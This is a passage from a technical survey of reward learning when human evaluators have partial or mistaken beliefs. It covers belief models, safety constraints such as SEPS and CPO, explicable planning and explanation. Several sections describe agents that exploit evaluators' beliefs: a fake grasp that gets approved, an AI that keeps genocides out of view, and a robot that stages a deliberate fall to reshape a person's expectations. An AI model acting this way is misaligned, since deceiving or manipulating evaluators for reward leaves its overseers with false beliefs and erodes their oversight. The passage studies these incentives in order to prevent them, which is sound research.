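- the feature beliefs, ε(o), which list how much of each feature the person thinks is present after seeing o;
- the set V of rewards the person might have.

The person's reward, r_H, assigns one number to each feature ω. The return function and the observation return function are then

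G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ)_ω r_H(ω)

G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε(o)_ω r_H(ω)

Feedback reveals G_O, but the agent should maximise G. Because r_H appears in both, the learner can infer r_H from feedback using what the person believed, then apply it to what actually happened. The evaluators' approval of the robot hand would then count as evidence that they value grasping, and the fake grasp would get no reward. The same approach works when the person sees everything but can't understand it, as with a long proof that contains a subtle error.

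A belief model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the return function. Lang and Forré point out that a model with the single feature "goodness" always fits, but the designer would already have to know how good every trajectory is to write down its ontology.

### Two features and two observations

Suppose the person cares only about walking time and slips, and counts each minute as −1 and each slip as −10. The long route takes four minutes and the short route takes one. A wall hides the whole short route, and the person believes that the robot slips there half the time. They score two observations. In the first, the robot takes the long route. In the second, it disappears behind the wall and comes out at the goal.

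| Observation | Minutes believed | Slips believed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Behind the wall | 1 | 0.5 | −6 |

A learner that knows the two middle columns can write m for the reward per minute and s for the reward per slip, and solve

4m = −4

m + 0.5s = −6

This gives m = −1 and s = −10, the person's actual reward. They never saw a slip and were wrong about how often slips happen, but the learner can still work out that the short route is really worth −2.

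Now suppose the person doesn't realize that the robot might slip. They believe the hidden trip contains one minute of walking and no slips, and score it at −1. The equations become 4m = −4 and m = −1, which don't constrain s. A reward of +10 per slip fits the scores as well as −10 does, and a robot trained with the +10 reward would seek out ice to slip on.

The general rule uses the kernel again. Let E be the matrix of feature beliefs, with one row for each observation, and let Λ convert a reward into returns using the ontology. Two rewards produce the same feedback exactly when their difference is in ker E. The remaining ambiguity in the return function is therefore

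Λ(ker E ∩ V)

The remaining ambiguity about the return disappears when no reward change in ker E ∩ V alters the return of any possible trajectory. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. The model is complete if each trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of the feature beliefs in E. This condition is also necessary if V contains every reward.

In the first case, a crossing with a slip has features (1, 1), which equal 2 × (1, 0.5) − 0.25 × (4, 0). In the second case, no weighted sum of (4, 0) and (1, 0) contains a slip.

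The feature beliefs must therefore be varied, but they need not be accurate. Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who overlooks a security vulnerability in a piece of code. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in the code they see, a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits their feedback. Adding a piece of code in which they notice a vulnerability removes the ambiguity, even though they still overlook the first. Prior knowledge about the person's reward can also remove the ambiguity by shrinking V.

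The example also assumes that people can give exact scores. If the person could only compare the two observations, the learner would have the single equation 3m − 0.5s = 2, which many rewards satisfy. A third clip with a visible slip would provide the missing information.

### Errors in the learner's model

Knowing someone's beliefs exactly is a demanding requirement. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed B causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. But the constant of proportionality can be large when the feedback barely distinguishes one reward from another.

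On the floor with the hidden short route, if the person believes the probability is 0.5 but the learner assumes they believe it is 0.48, the learner infers a penalty of 10.4 instead of 10. If the person believed it was 0.05 and the learner assumed 0.03, the same error of 0.02 would give a penalty of 16.7.

Zolnouri and Cayci prove their bound for a learner whose own model of the dynamics and the sensors is inexact. The learner uses this model in a filter, which updates the probability of each hidden state after every action and observation.

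Let w be the true weights in a linear reward, ŵ the learner's estimate, d the number of weights and N the number of comparisons. Each clip has L steps, b is the largest size of a step's feature vector, and M is the largest permitted size of w. The filter's average error on every clip is at most e. With high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (2/ρ) √(c / ((c − 1)N)) × √(d log(1 + 4L²b² / (ζd)) + 2 log(1/δ))
+ (8Lbe / (ρ√ζ)) × (1 + LbM/2)
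+ 2M√ζ

The norm on the left gives more weight to directions in which the compared clips differed more. The constant c can be any number above 1, and δ is the permitted chance that the sampling part of the bound fails. For e above zero, the other two quantities are

ζ = 16cL²b²e(1 + e)

ρ = 1 / (2 + exp(2LbM) + exp(−2LbM))

For small e, the last two terms of the bound shrink in proportion to √e, so halving them requires a filter four times as accurate.

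The bound is very loose because 1/ρ grows exponentially with LbM, the largest possible size of a clip's return. If LbM is 5, e must be below about 0.00003 for the bound to improve on one that uses only the permitted range of the weights. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the errors scale than for predicting their size.

The guarantee for the filter can also require a lot of randomness. If the sensors distinguish states almost perfectly, the next-state probabilities from any two states have to overlap by more than about 75%.

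Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people's choices follow the beliefs an exact filter would produce with the true model, so a person may be uncertain about the state but is never mistaken about the dynamics. The reward part of the proof depends only on the distance between the learner's beliefs and those behind the choices. It should therefore extend to a person who is mistaken about the dynamics, if e measures the learner's distance from that person's beliefs. Then e would be small for a learner that reproduced the person's mistakes, and could be large for one that tracked the true state perfectly. The filter guarantee would not carry over, because it keeps the learner's beliefs close to the correct ones, which a mistaken person does not hold.

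### Covering a belief model nobody can write down

A designer will rarely know which features a person cares about, let alone what the person believes about each one. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can replace the true one. A model covers the true one if, for every reward the true model allows, it has some reward that produces the same return for every trajectory and the same feedback for every observation. The covering model can use entirely different features from the person's.

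If the covering model is also complete, the learner will get the correct return function from any of the model's rewards that reproduces the feedback. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one, so a more flexible model may need more varied observations or a tighter restriction on the rewards.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a 2-by-2 grid. The evaluator watches from below, so they see left and right but not up and down. They want the hand to press when it is over the button and do not care how the scene is oriented.

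One model assigns a separate reward to pressing in each arrangement. It covers the evaluator's beliefs but is incomplete, because it could reward a press in one arrangement and penalise a press in its up–down mirror image without changing the feedback. Requiring equal rewards for arrangements that differ only by a rotation or reflection removes this ambiguity.

### A proposal that uses foundation models

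For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Its internal activations would serve as the features, in three steps:

1. Give each observation to a version of the network that interprets it as the evaluator would, and record the activations.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts the evaluator's feedback from these activations.
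3. Give full trajectories to the original network and apply the same linear function to its activations. The result is the estimated return for training the agent.

This works only if the same linear translation turns both versions' activations into the person's features, with the first version's matching what the person believes and the second's matching what is true. Lang and Forré find some support for this in sparse autoencoders, which extract interpretable features from a network's activations. The activations from the first step must also vary enough to make the model complete.

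Lang and Forré consider the first step the most speculative. The designer could prompt the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of the network from its training. But a prompt might change the network's answers without changing its activations. They cite research in which a network's activations sometimes reveal that a statement is true even when its output contradicts it.

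If the evaluator is limited only in what they can see, Lang and Forré propose using the same network for both steps and showing it only what the evaluator saw while it learns from the feedback. This is ordinary reward learning with one change, so it should be easy to try. But it would fail on the two-route floor if the network had learned the true slip chance. Its activations would represent 0.1 expected slips where the person imagined 0.5, and the learner would infer a penalty of 50. Lang and Forré limit this version to cases where a more capable observer could infer nothing more about what is hidden.

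A further problem arises when people compare clips that all contain exactly one delivery. Their choices cannot be used to infer how much they value deliveries, and the agent might later consider a plan with none. Lang and Forré leave the question of how much this matters to experiments.

Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and report no experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test since. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose feature beliefs are known, which would let researchers calculate the ambiguity in advance and check whether the learner fails where the theory predicts.

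### When the person's concepts match nothing in the world

All of these methods assume that what the person cares about corresponds to something in the agent's description of the world. Even comparing T_H with T assumes that both describe the same states. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that establishing this correspondence is the main conceptual difficulty in getting an AI to pursue human values.

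People mostly value things they infer, such as another person's happiness, rather than the sights and sounds they infer them from. These things are latent variables, parts of a person's model of the world that the person cannot observe directly. People want them to be real and not just seem real, yet the variables may have no meaning outside the model. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

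The problem also arises for things that do exist. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They rank a world lower if they notice a genocide in the pictures, so the AI may learn only to keep genocides out of the news. This is deceptive inflation on a much larger scale. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve the problem, because they would have to predict the consequences from their own beliefs, which may be false.

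Lang and Forré's framework can represent the ghosts as a feature that the person sometimes believes is present but that no real trajectory contains. The learner could then account for the ghosts when it interprets feedback and ignore them when it plans. The difficulty is then in choosing the ontology, because someone still has to decide what each of the person's concepts refers to. This is easy when the person has made a slip, but much harder when one of their concepts is partly mistaken.

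Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth borrowed the problem's name, replied that designers should not impose this translation from outside. Demski also questioned whether an AI should combine a person's values with its own beliefs. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, the person has good reason to distrust its plans, even if it understands their values perfectly. If the person trusts the AI's model of the world, an AI that reasoned from the person's beliefs would trust that model too, so it would lose nothing by using their beliefs.

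Demski wants an AI to use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, rather than copy their current ones. On the two-route floor, the robot would then take the short route only if the person would, on reflection, accept its evidence that it slips just 10% of the time.

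## Safety limits and beliefs that change

An agent that behaves as people expect can be dangerous when their expectations are wrong. In Gong and Zhang's driving study, the car trained only on people's expectations braked on a slippery road and came dangerously close to the car in front.

An overconfident person creates the same problem on the two-route floor. Suppose they believe the robot has a 2% chance of slipping on the short route, but the floor has iced over and the true chance is 50%. They value the short route at −1.2 and expect the robot to take it 94% of the time. The short route's true value is −6, which is worse than the long route's −4. A robot that maximises the surrogate reward takes the short route and slips on half its trips.

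### Limits on cost and performance

In 2025, Hanni and colleagues developed Safe Explicable Policy Search (SEPS) to prevent this. Their example is a self-driving car joining a motorway. The passenger expects it to merge as fast as it can, which may be unsafe. The most energy-efficient plan is to slow down and wait for a large gap. A safe compromise is to brake and accelerate gently while looking for a suitable gap.

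SEPS looks for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ_t γ^t u_H(s_t, a_t)]

subject to E[Σ_t γ^t r_A(s_t, a_t)] ≥ d₀

and E[Σ_t γ^t C_i(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d_i for every i

Each C_i is a safety cost, such as 1 for every collision, and d_i is its limit. d₀ is the lowest acceptable engineered return. The person's model of the world affects only u_H, and all the averages are over outcomes under T. An earlier planning method instead calculated the person's expected return under T_H, which required both models and a search through every deterministic policy.

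Suppose each slip on the icy floor counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.05 per trip. SEPS then takes the short route on one trip in ten and the long route on the rest, provided d₀ is low enough to allow this.

### Staying safe during training

A robot that learns by trial and error could do a lot of damage before it finds a safe policy. SEPS therefore builds on an algorithm that tries to respect the limits at every update, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, call CPO. If x is the change in the policy's parameters, each update approximately solves

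maximise gᵀx

subject to c₀ − b₀ᵀx ≤ 0, c₁ + b₁ᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The vectors g, b₀ and b₁ are the gradients of the expected surrogate reward, the engineered return and the safety cost. The number c₀ is d₀ minus the current return, and c₁ is the current cost minus d₁. The first two conditions keep the predicted return and cost within their limits. The third keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. H describes how quickly the KL divergence between the two policies grows.

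If the current policy is within both limits, the solution has the form

x = η H⁻¹(g + ν₀b₀ − ν₁b₁)

where η sets the length of the step. Each ν is zero unless its limit restricts the step. The policy therefore moves towards the expected behaviour, with only as much correction for return and cost as the limits require. If the policy has broken a limit, SEPS temporarily ignores explicability and takes the step that reduces the violation fastest. The published formula for this recovery step has the wrong sign for the return limit, and would lower the return further if someone used it literally.

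Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected cost after an update is at most

d₁ + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

In each state, the new policy's next action changes the old policy's expected cost by some average amount, and ε is the size of the largest such change, up or down. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the cost could exceed its limit by up to 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.07. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this analysis and notes that such bounds also omit the error from estimating costs from samples.

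"Safe during learning" therefore means that the average cost should stay near its limit, provided training starts from a safe policy and the estimates are good. Individual trips can still be unsafe. On the icy floor, the robot has a 50% chance of slipping whenever it takes the short route. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a shield, a separate mechanism that blocks unsafe actions.

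### Hazards, buttons and a glass

Hanni and colleagues tested SEPS in Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They assumed u_H was already available. In the first task, the robot has to reach a goal. The simulated user doesn't know about some hazardous areas and thinks certain boxes are fragile.

A robot trained only on the engineered reward pushed a box out of the way. Robots trained on the surrogate reward or on a weighted sum with λ = 2 avoided the boxes but entered the hazardous areas. The robot trained with SEPS avoided both. However, the other robots were trained without the safety cost, so they were not penalized for entering the hazardous areas.

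The paper also reports that SEPS outperformed the other methods on both the engineered reward and the surrogate reward. Some of this advantage must come from training, because a method with extra constraints cannot score higher on an objective than a method that optimises it perfectly. Hanni and colleagues trained the other robots with a different algorithm.

The second task is a better test of the return limit, because every method had a safety constraint. The user expects the robot to press two buttons on its way to the goal. SEPS had to keep its return at 0 or above and its average cost at 2.5 or below, and it pressed only the nearer button. Without the return limit, the robot pressed both and earned a poor return. With a weighted sum (λ = 3), the robot also pressed the nearer button, but it wandered and earned a lower return than SEPS. The results are learning curves, averaged over three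 runs in one version of the paper and eight in another.

Hanni and colleagues also had a robot arm pass a cup to someone at a table. The person expected the robot to place the cup nearby, but a glass, represented by a plastic bottle, was in the way. The robot that followed this expectation knocked the bottle over. The SEPS robot gently pushed it aside and put the cup where the person wanted it. The researchers left a study with human participants to future work, so nobody has yet shown that people find SEPS more explicable.

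### Limits compared with weights

A limit is easier to set than λ because it is in the same units as the return or the cost. Doubling u_H changes the effect of λ but leaves the SEPS solution the same. But the SEPS objective gives no credit for return above d₀. With d₀ = −4 on the original two-route floor, the robot would always take the long route and lose 2 units of return per trip, however small the gain in explicability.

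A limit can also select policies that a fixed weight cannot. On the original floor, the long route's average surrogate reward is 2.69 higher than the short route's, but its return is 2 lower. If d₀ is −3, SEPS has the robot take each route half the time. A robot that maximises r_A + λu_H always takes the short route when λ is below 0.74 and always takes the long route above it. At exactly 0.74, every mixture scores the same, so training could produce any of them. The entropy terms in the original EPS would allow an even split at λ = 0.84, but the designer would have to find that value.

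*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the hub between them. If the regions have a higher weight than the hub, the robot stays in one region forever. If they have a lower weight, it spends half its time in the hub, more than the third left over. If all the weights are equal, every policy is optimal.

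This is consistent with *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), which proves that a constrained problem and its weighted version can have the same optimal value. Even with the right weights, a policy that is optimal for the weighted version may violate the limits. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adjusting the weights while the robot operates, raising a weight whenever the robot falls short of the corresponding requirement.

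| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed positive weights | No other policy improves one objective without making another worse | Training finds the exact optimum |
| CPO, as in SEPS | Expected cost exceeds its limit by no more than the bound after each update | A step within the limits exists, and the estimates are exact |
| Weights adjusted during operation | Long-run averages meet every limit, and the main objective is close to its best value | Some policy meets every limit with room to spare, rewards are bounded, and estimates of the averages are unbiased |

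None of these methods protects people from a hazard that the designer left out of the costs. When no policy satisfies both limits, Hanni and colleagues suggest relaxing the return limit, but they do not know how to bound the loss.

### Beliefs that change as the person watches

SEPS and EPS both treat the person's expectations as fixed while the agent acts, although people learn from what they see. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) describes a robot that accounts for this learning when it plans. In the paper's example, a robot retrieves valuables from a burning building, and its supervisor does not know that it has to avoid heat. The robot's first detour surprises the supervisor but suggests that the robot is avoiding the fire, so the supervisor expects later detours.

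Suppose someone watching the two-route floor thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot slips half the time and a 20% chance that it slips only 10% of the time. They assume that the robot knows which is true and chooses routes by the Boltzmann rule, so they give the short route a 27% chance. If the robot takes it, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower slip chance from 20% to 65%. The person then gives the short route a 61% chance on the next trip, so seeing one unexpected trip helps them predict later ones.

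Hanni and Zhang's method keeps a probability for each model the person might hold. After every action, it works out which models would have made that action likely and shifts the person's probable beliefs towards them. It then chooses the plan with the highest value of

average explicability of the actions − w × cost of the plan

where w is a weight. An action's explicability is the probability that it begins a plan the person would expect from the current state. Taken literally, the published formula calculates this with beliefs that the action has already changed. The first short trip would then score 61% instead of 27%, which understates how surprising it was.

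In a block-stacking task with 16 possible models, the simulated observer's belief in the correct model rose gradually over ten problems. It rose more slowly when 40% of the observations were noisy. Hanni and Zhang also compared plans on four problems. The active plans had the same cost as the lowest-cost plans, while plans that assumed fixed expectations had costs 1 or 2 higher. But the active plan was more explicable than the lowest-cost plan on only one problem, and tied with it on the other three.

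They then asked 60 people to watch a taxi's schedule, with 20 for each plan. Participants initially believed traffic was light, when it was actually heavy.

| Plan | Payoff | Explicability score | Traffic people inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
| Explicable, fixed beliefs | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light |
| Active explicable | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy |

The active plan corrected most people's beliefs with a small loss of reward. Participants also reported less mental workload with it than with the most profitable plan (p = 0.016). Evidence of a difference from the fixed-belief plan was weaker (p = 0.064).

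The fixed-belief plan had the highest explicability score even though it left people with a false belief. The objective does not reward the taxi for informing people. If the payoff is treated as a negative cost, the active plan is the best of the three only when the weight w is between about 0.003 and 0.02. With a lower w, the taxi would choose the plan that misled people.

### Explaining instead of adapting

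An agent can also keep its efficient plan and explain it to the person. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model. On the original two-route floor, telling the person that the slip chance is 0.1 would be enough to make the short route the better choice.

Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its body. Someone who doesn't know this sees no reason for the tucking. The shortest sufficient explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm, because adding this fact to the person's model makes the robot's plan optimal in that model. They call this a minimally complete explanation.

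To find one, their algorithm lists every fact in the two models, including each action's requirements, effects and cost. It then does the following:

1. Start with the person's model.
2. Make one correction towards the robot's model.
3. Check whether the robot's plan is now optimal.
4. If not, try other corrections and combinations, always exploring the smallest sets first.

The first set that works is therefore the smallest. But it may stop working once the person learns more. If they later discover that Fetch must also crouch before moving, they may expect a separate crouching action, because they do not know that tucking the arm lowers the body too. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that would remain valid after any further corrections. The algorithm finds it by starting from the robot's model and searching for the largest set of the person's errors that it can safely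 leave uncorrected.

In four block-stacking problems where the models differed in ten ways, the complete explanations contained two or three corrections and the monotonic ones three to five. In a delivery task with five differences, both kinds contained four or five. The search also slows as the number of differences grows. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A faster approximation gave nearly the same results, but on two delivery problems it returned three corrections when five were necessary.

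These methods assume that the robot knows the person's model, that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can, and that the person will believe the explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that the number of corrections is only a rough measure of difficulty.

The corrections must agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the planner could offer explanations that are false according to that model. Even true explanations can be selective, because the shortest one leaves out every correction that does not affect the current plan.

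### When an agent gains by changing beliefs

An agent rewarded for matching people's beliefs may gain by making those beliefs easier to match. Suppose the surrogate reward on the original floor always reflects the person's current beliefs, and d₀ is low enough to allow the long route and an occasional fall. A robot that always takes the long route scores −0.127 per trip. If one deliberate fall on the short route convinced the person that the robot always slips there, they would expect the long route 99.9% of the time, and the robot's score would rise to −0.001.

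The fall is surprising, so it lowers the robot's surrogate reward by an extra 2.69, which the robot recovers after 22 more trips. Informing the person would be less rewarding for the robot than frightening them. If they knew that the true slip chance was 0.1, the robot would average −0.45 on the short route under SEPS, because even someone with accurate beliefs cannot predict each slip.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this incentive more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the agent's actions can change the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs as well as preferences. An agent influences the person if this state develops differently than it would if the agent did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

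One of their theorems covers a deterministic setting with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from the first to the second. If the agent can get a higher average reward after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the planning period is long enough. The theorem assumes that the person's state at each moment determines the reward. A shorter planning period can remove some of these incentives, but it can also lead the agent to ignore long-term harm. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later.

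Freezing u_H, as SEPS does, removes the direct reward for changing the person's mind, but the robot may then keep following expectations the person has abandoned. Carroll and colleagues found flaws in all eight objectives they compared. One forbids any influence, which left inaction as the only option in most of their examples. Another allows influence only if the person would prefer the result to inaction in every cognitive state they could reach, which can be just as restrictive.

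Their definition of influence does not distinguish teaching from manipulation, so telling the person the true slip chance counts as influence, just as staging a fall does. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds a similar difficulty with rules against hiding information, because an assistant may interfere with what a person sees to communicate something it knows or to find out what the person wants. The incentive to find out what the person wants by interfering disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences directly, but people's irrational decisions can create another incentive to interfere.

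### Calibration and manipulation

Dandekar and colleagues found that a short video of a car's driving could change people's preferences, so they needed to distinguish informing people from manipulating them. They propose that demonstrations inform people if they are representative of how the agent actually behaves, as an unfiltered sample from the current policy is, and manipulate people if the designer hides the failures. They recommend showing new samples throughout training so that people's beliefs stay calibrated as the agent changes.

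This rule is useful to designers because someone else could check it, but it leaves several problems unsolved. Even a randomly chosen sample of trips can mislead people. If the robot slips on 10% of its short trips, a sample of five will show no slips 59% of the time. And if the robot never takes the short route, watching more of its trips will not correct anyone's beliefs about that route.

More seriously, the rule limits what the designer selects but not what the agent does. If a robot has learned to stage falls, a representative sample will include them, so the video will accurately show the robot's behaviour but still give people a false belief about the floor.

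Recent definitions depend on how the influence works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, and deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. "Deliberately" is hard to apply to a robot that fell because training rewarded falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about where manipulation ends and rational persuasion begins in practice.

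*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes letting people's meta-preferences (their preferences about how their own preferences and beliefs should change) determine which policies are allowed. Meta-preferences could limit how far a system may shift someone's beliefs, much as SEPS limits safety costs. A person might allow the robot to change their estimate of the slip chance by showing them ordinary trips, but not by staging a fall. To enforce such a limit, the agent would need to estimate the person's beliefs before and after its actions, and surrogate rewards were meant to make such estimates unnecessary. The agent's actions may also change the meta-preferences themselves.
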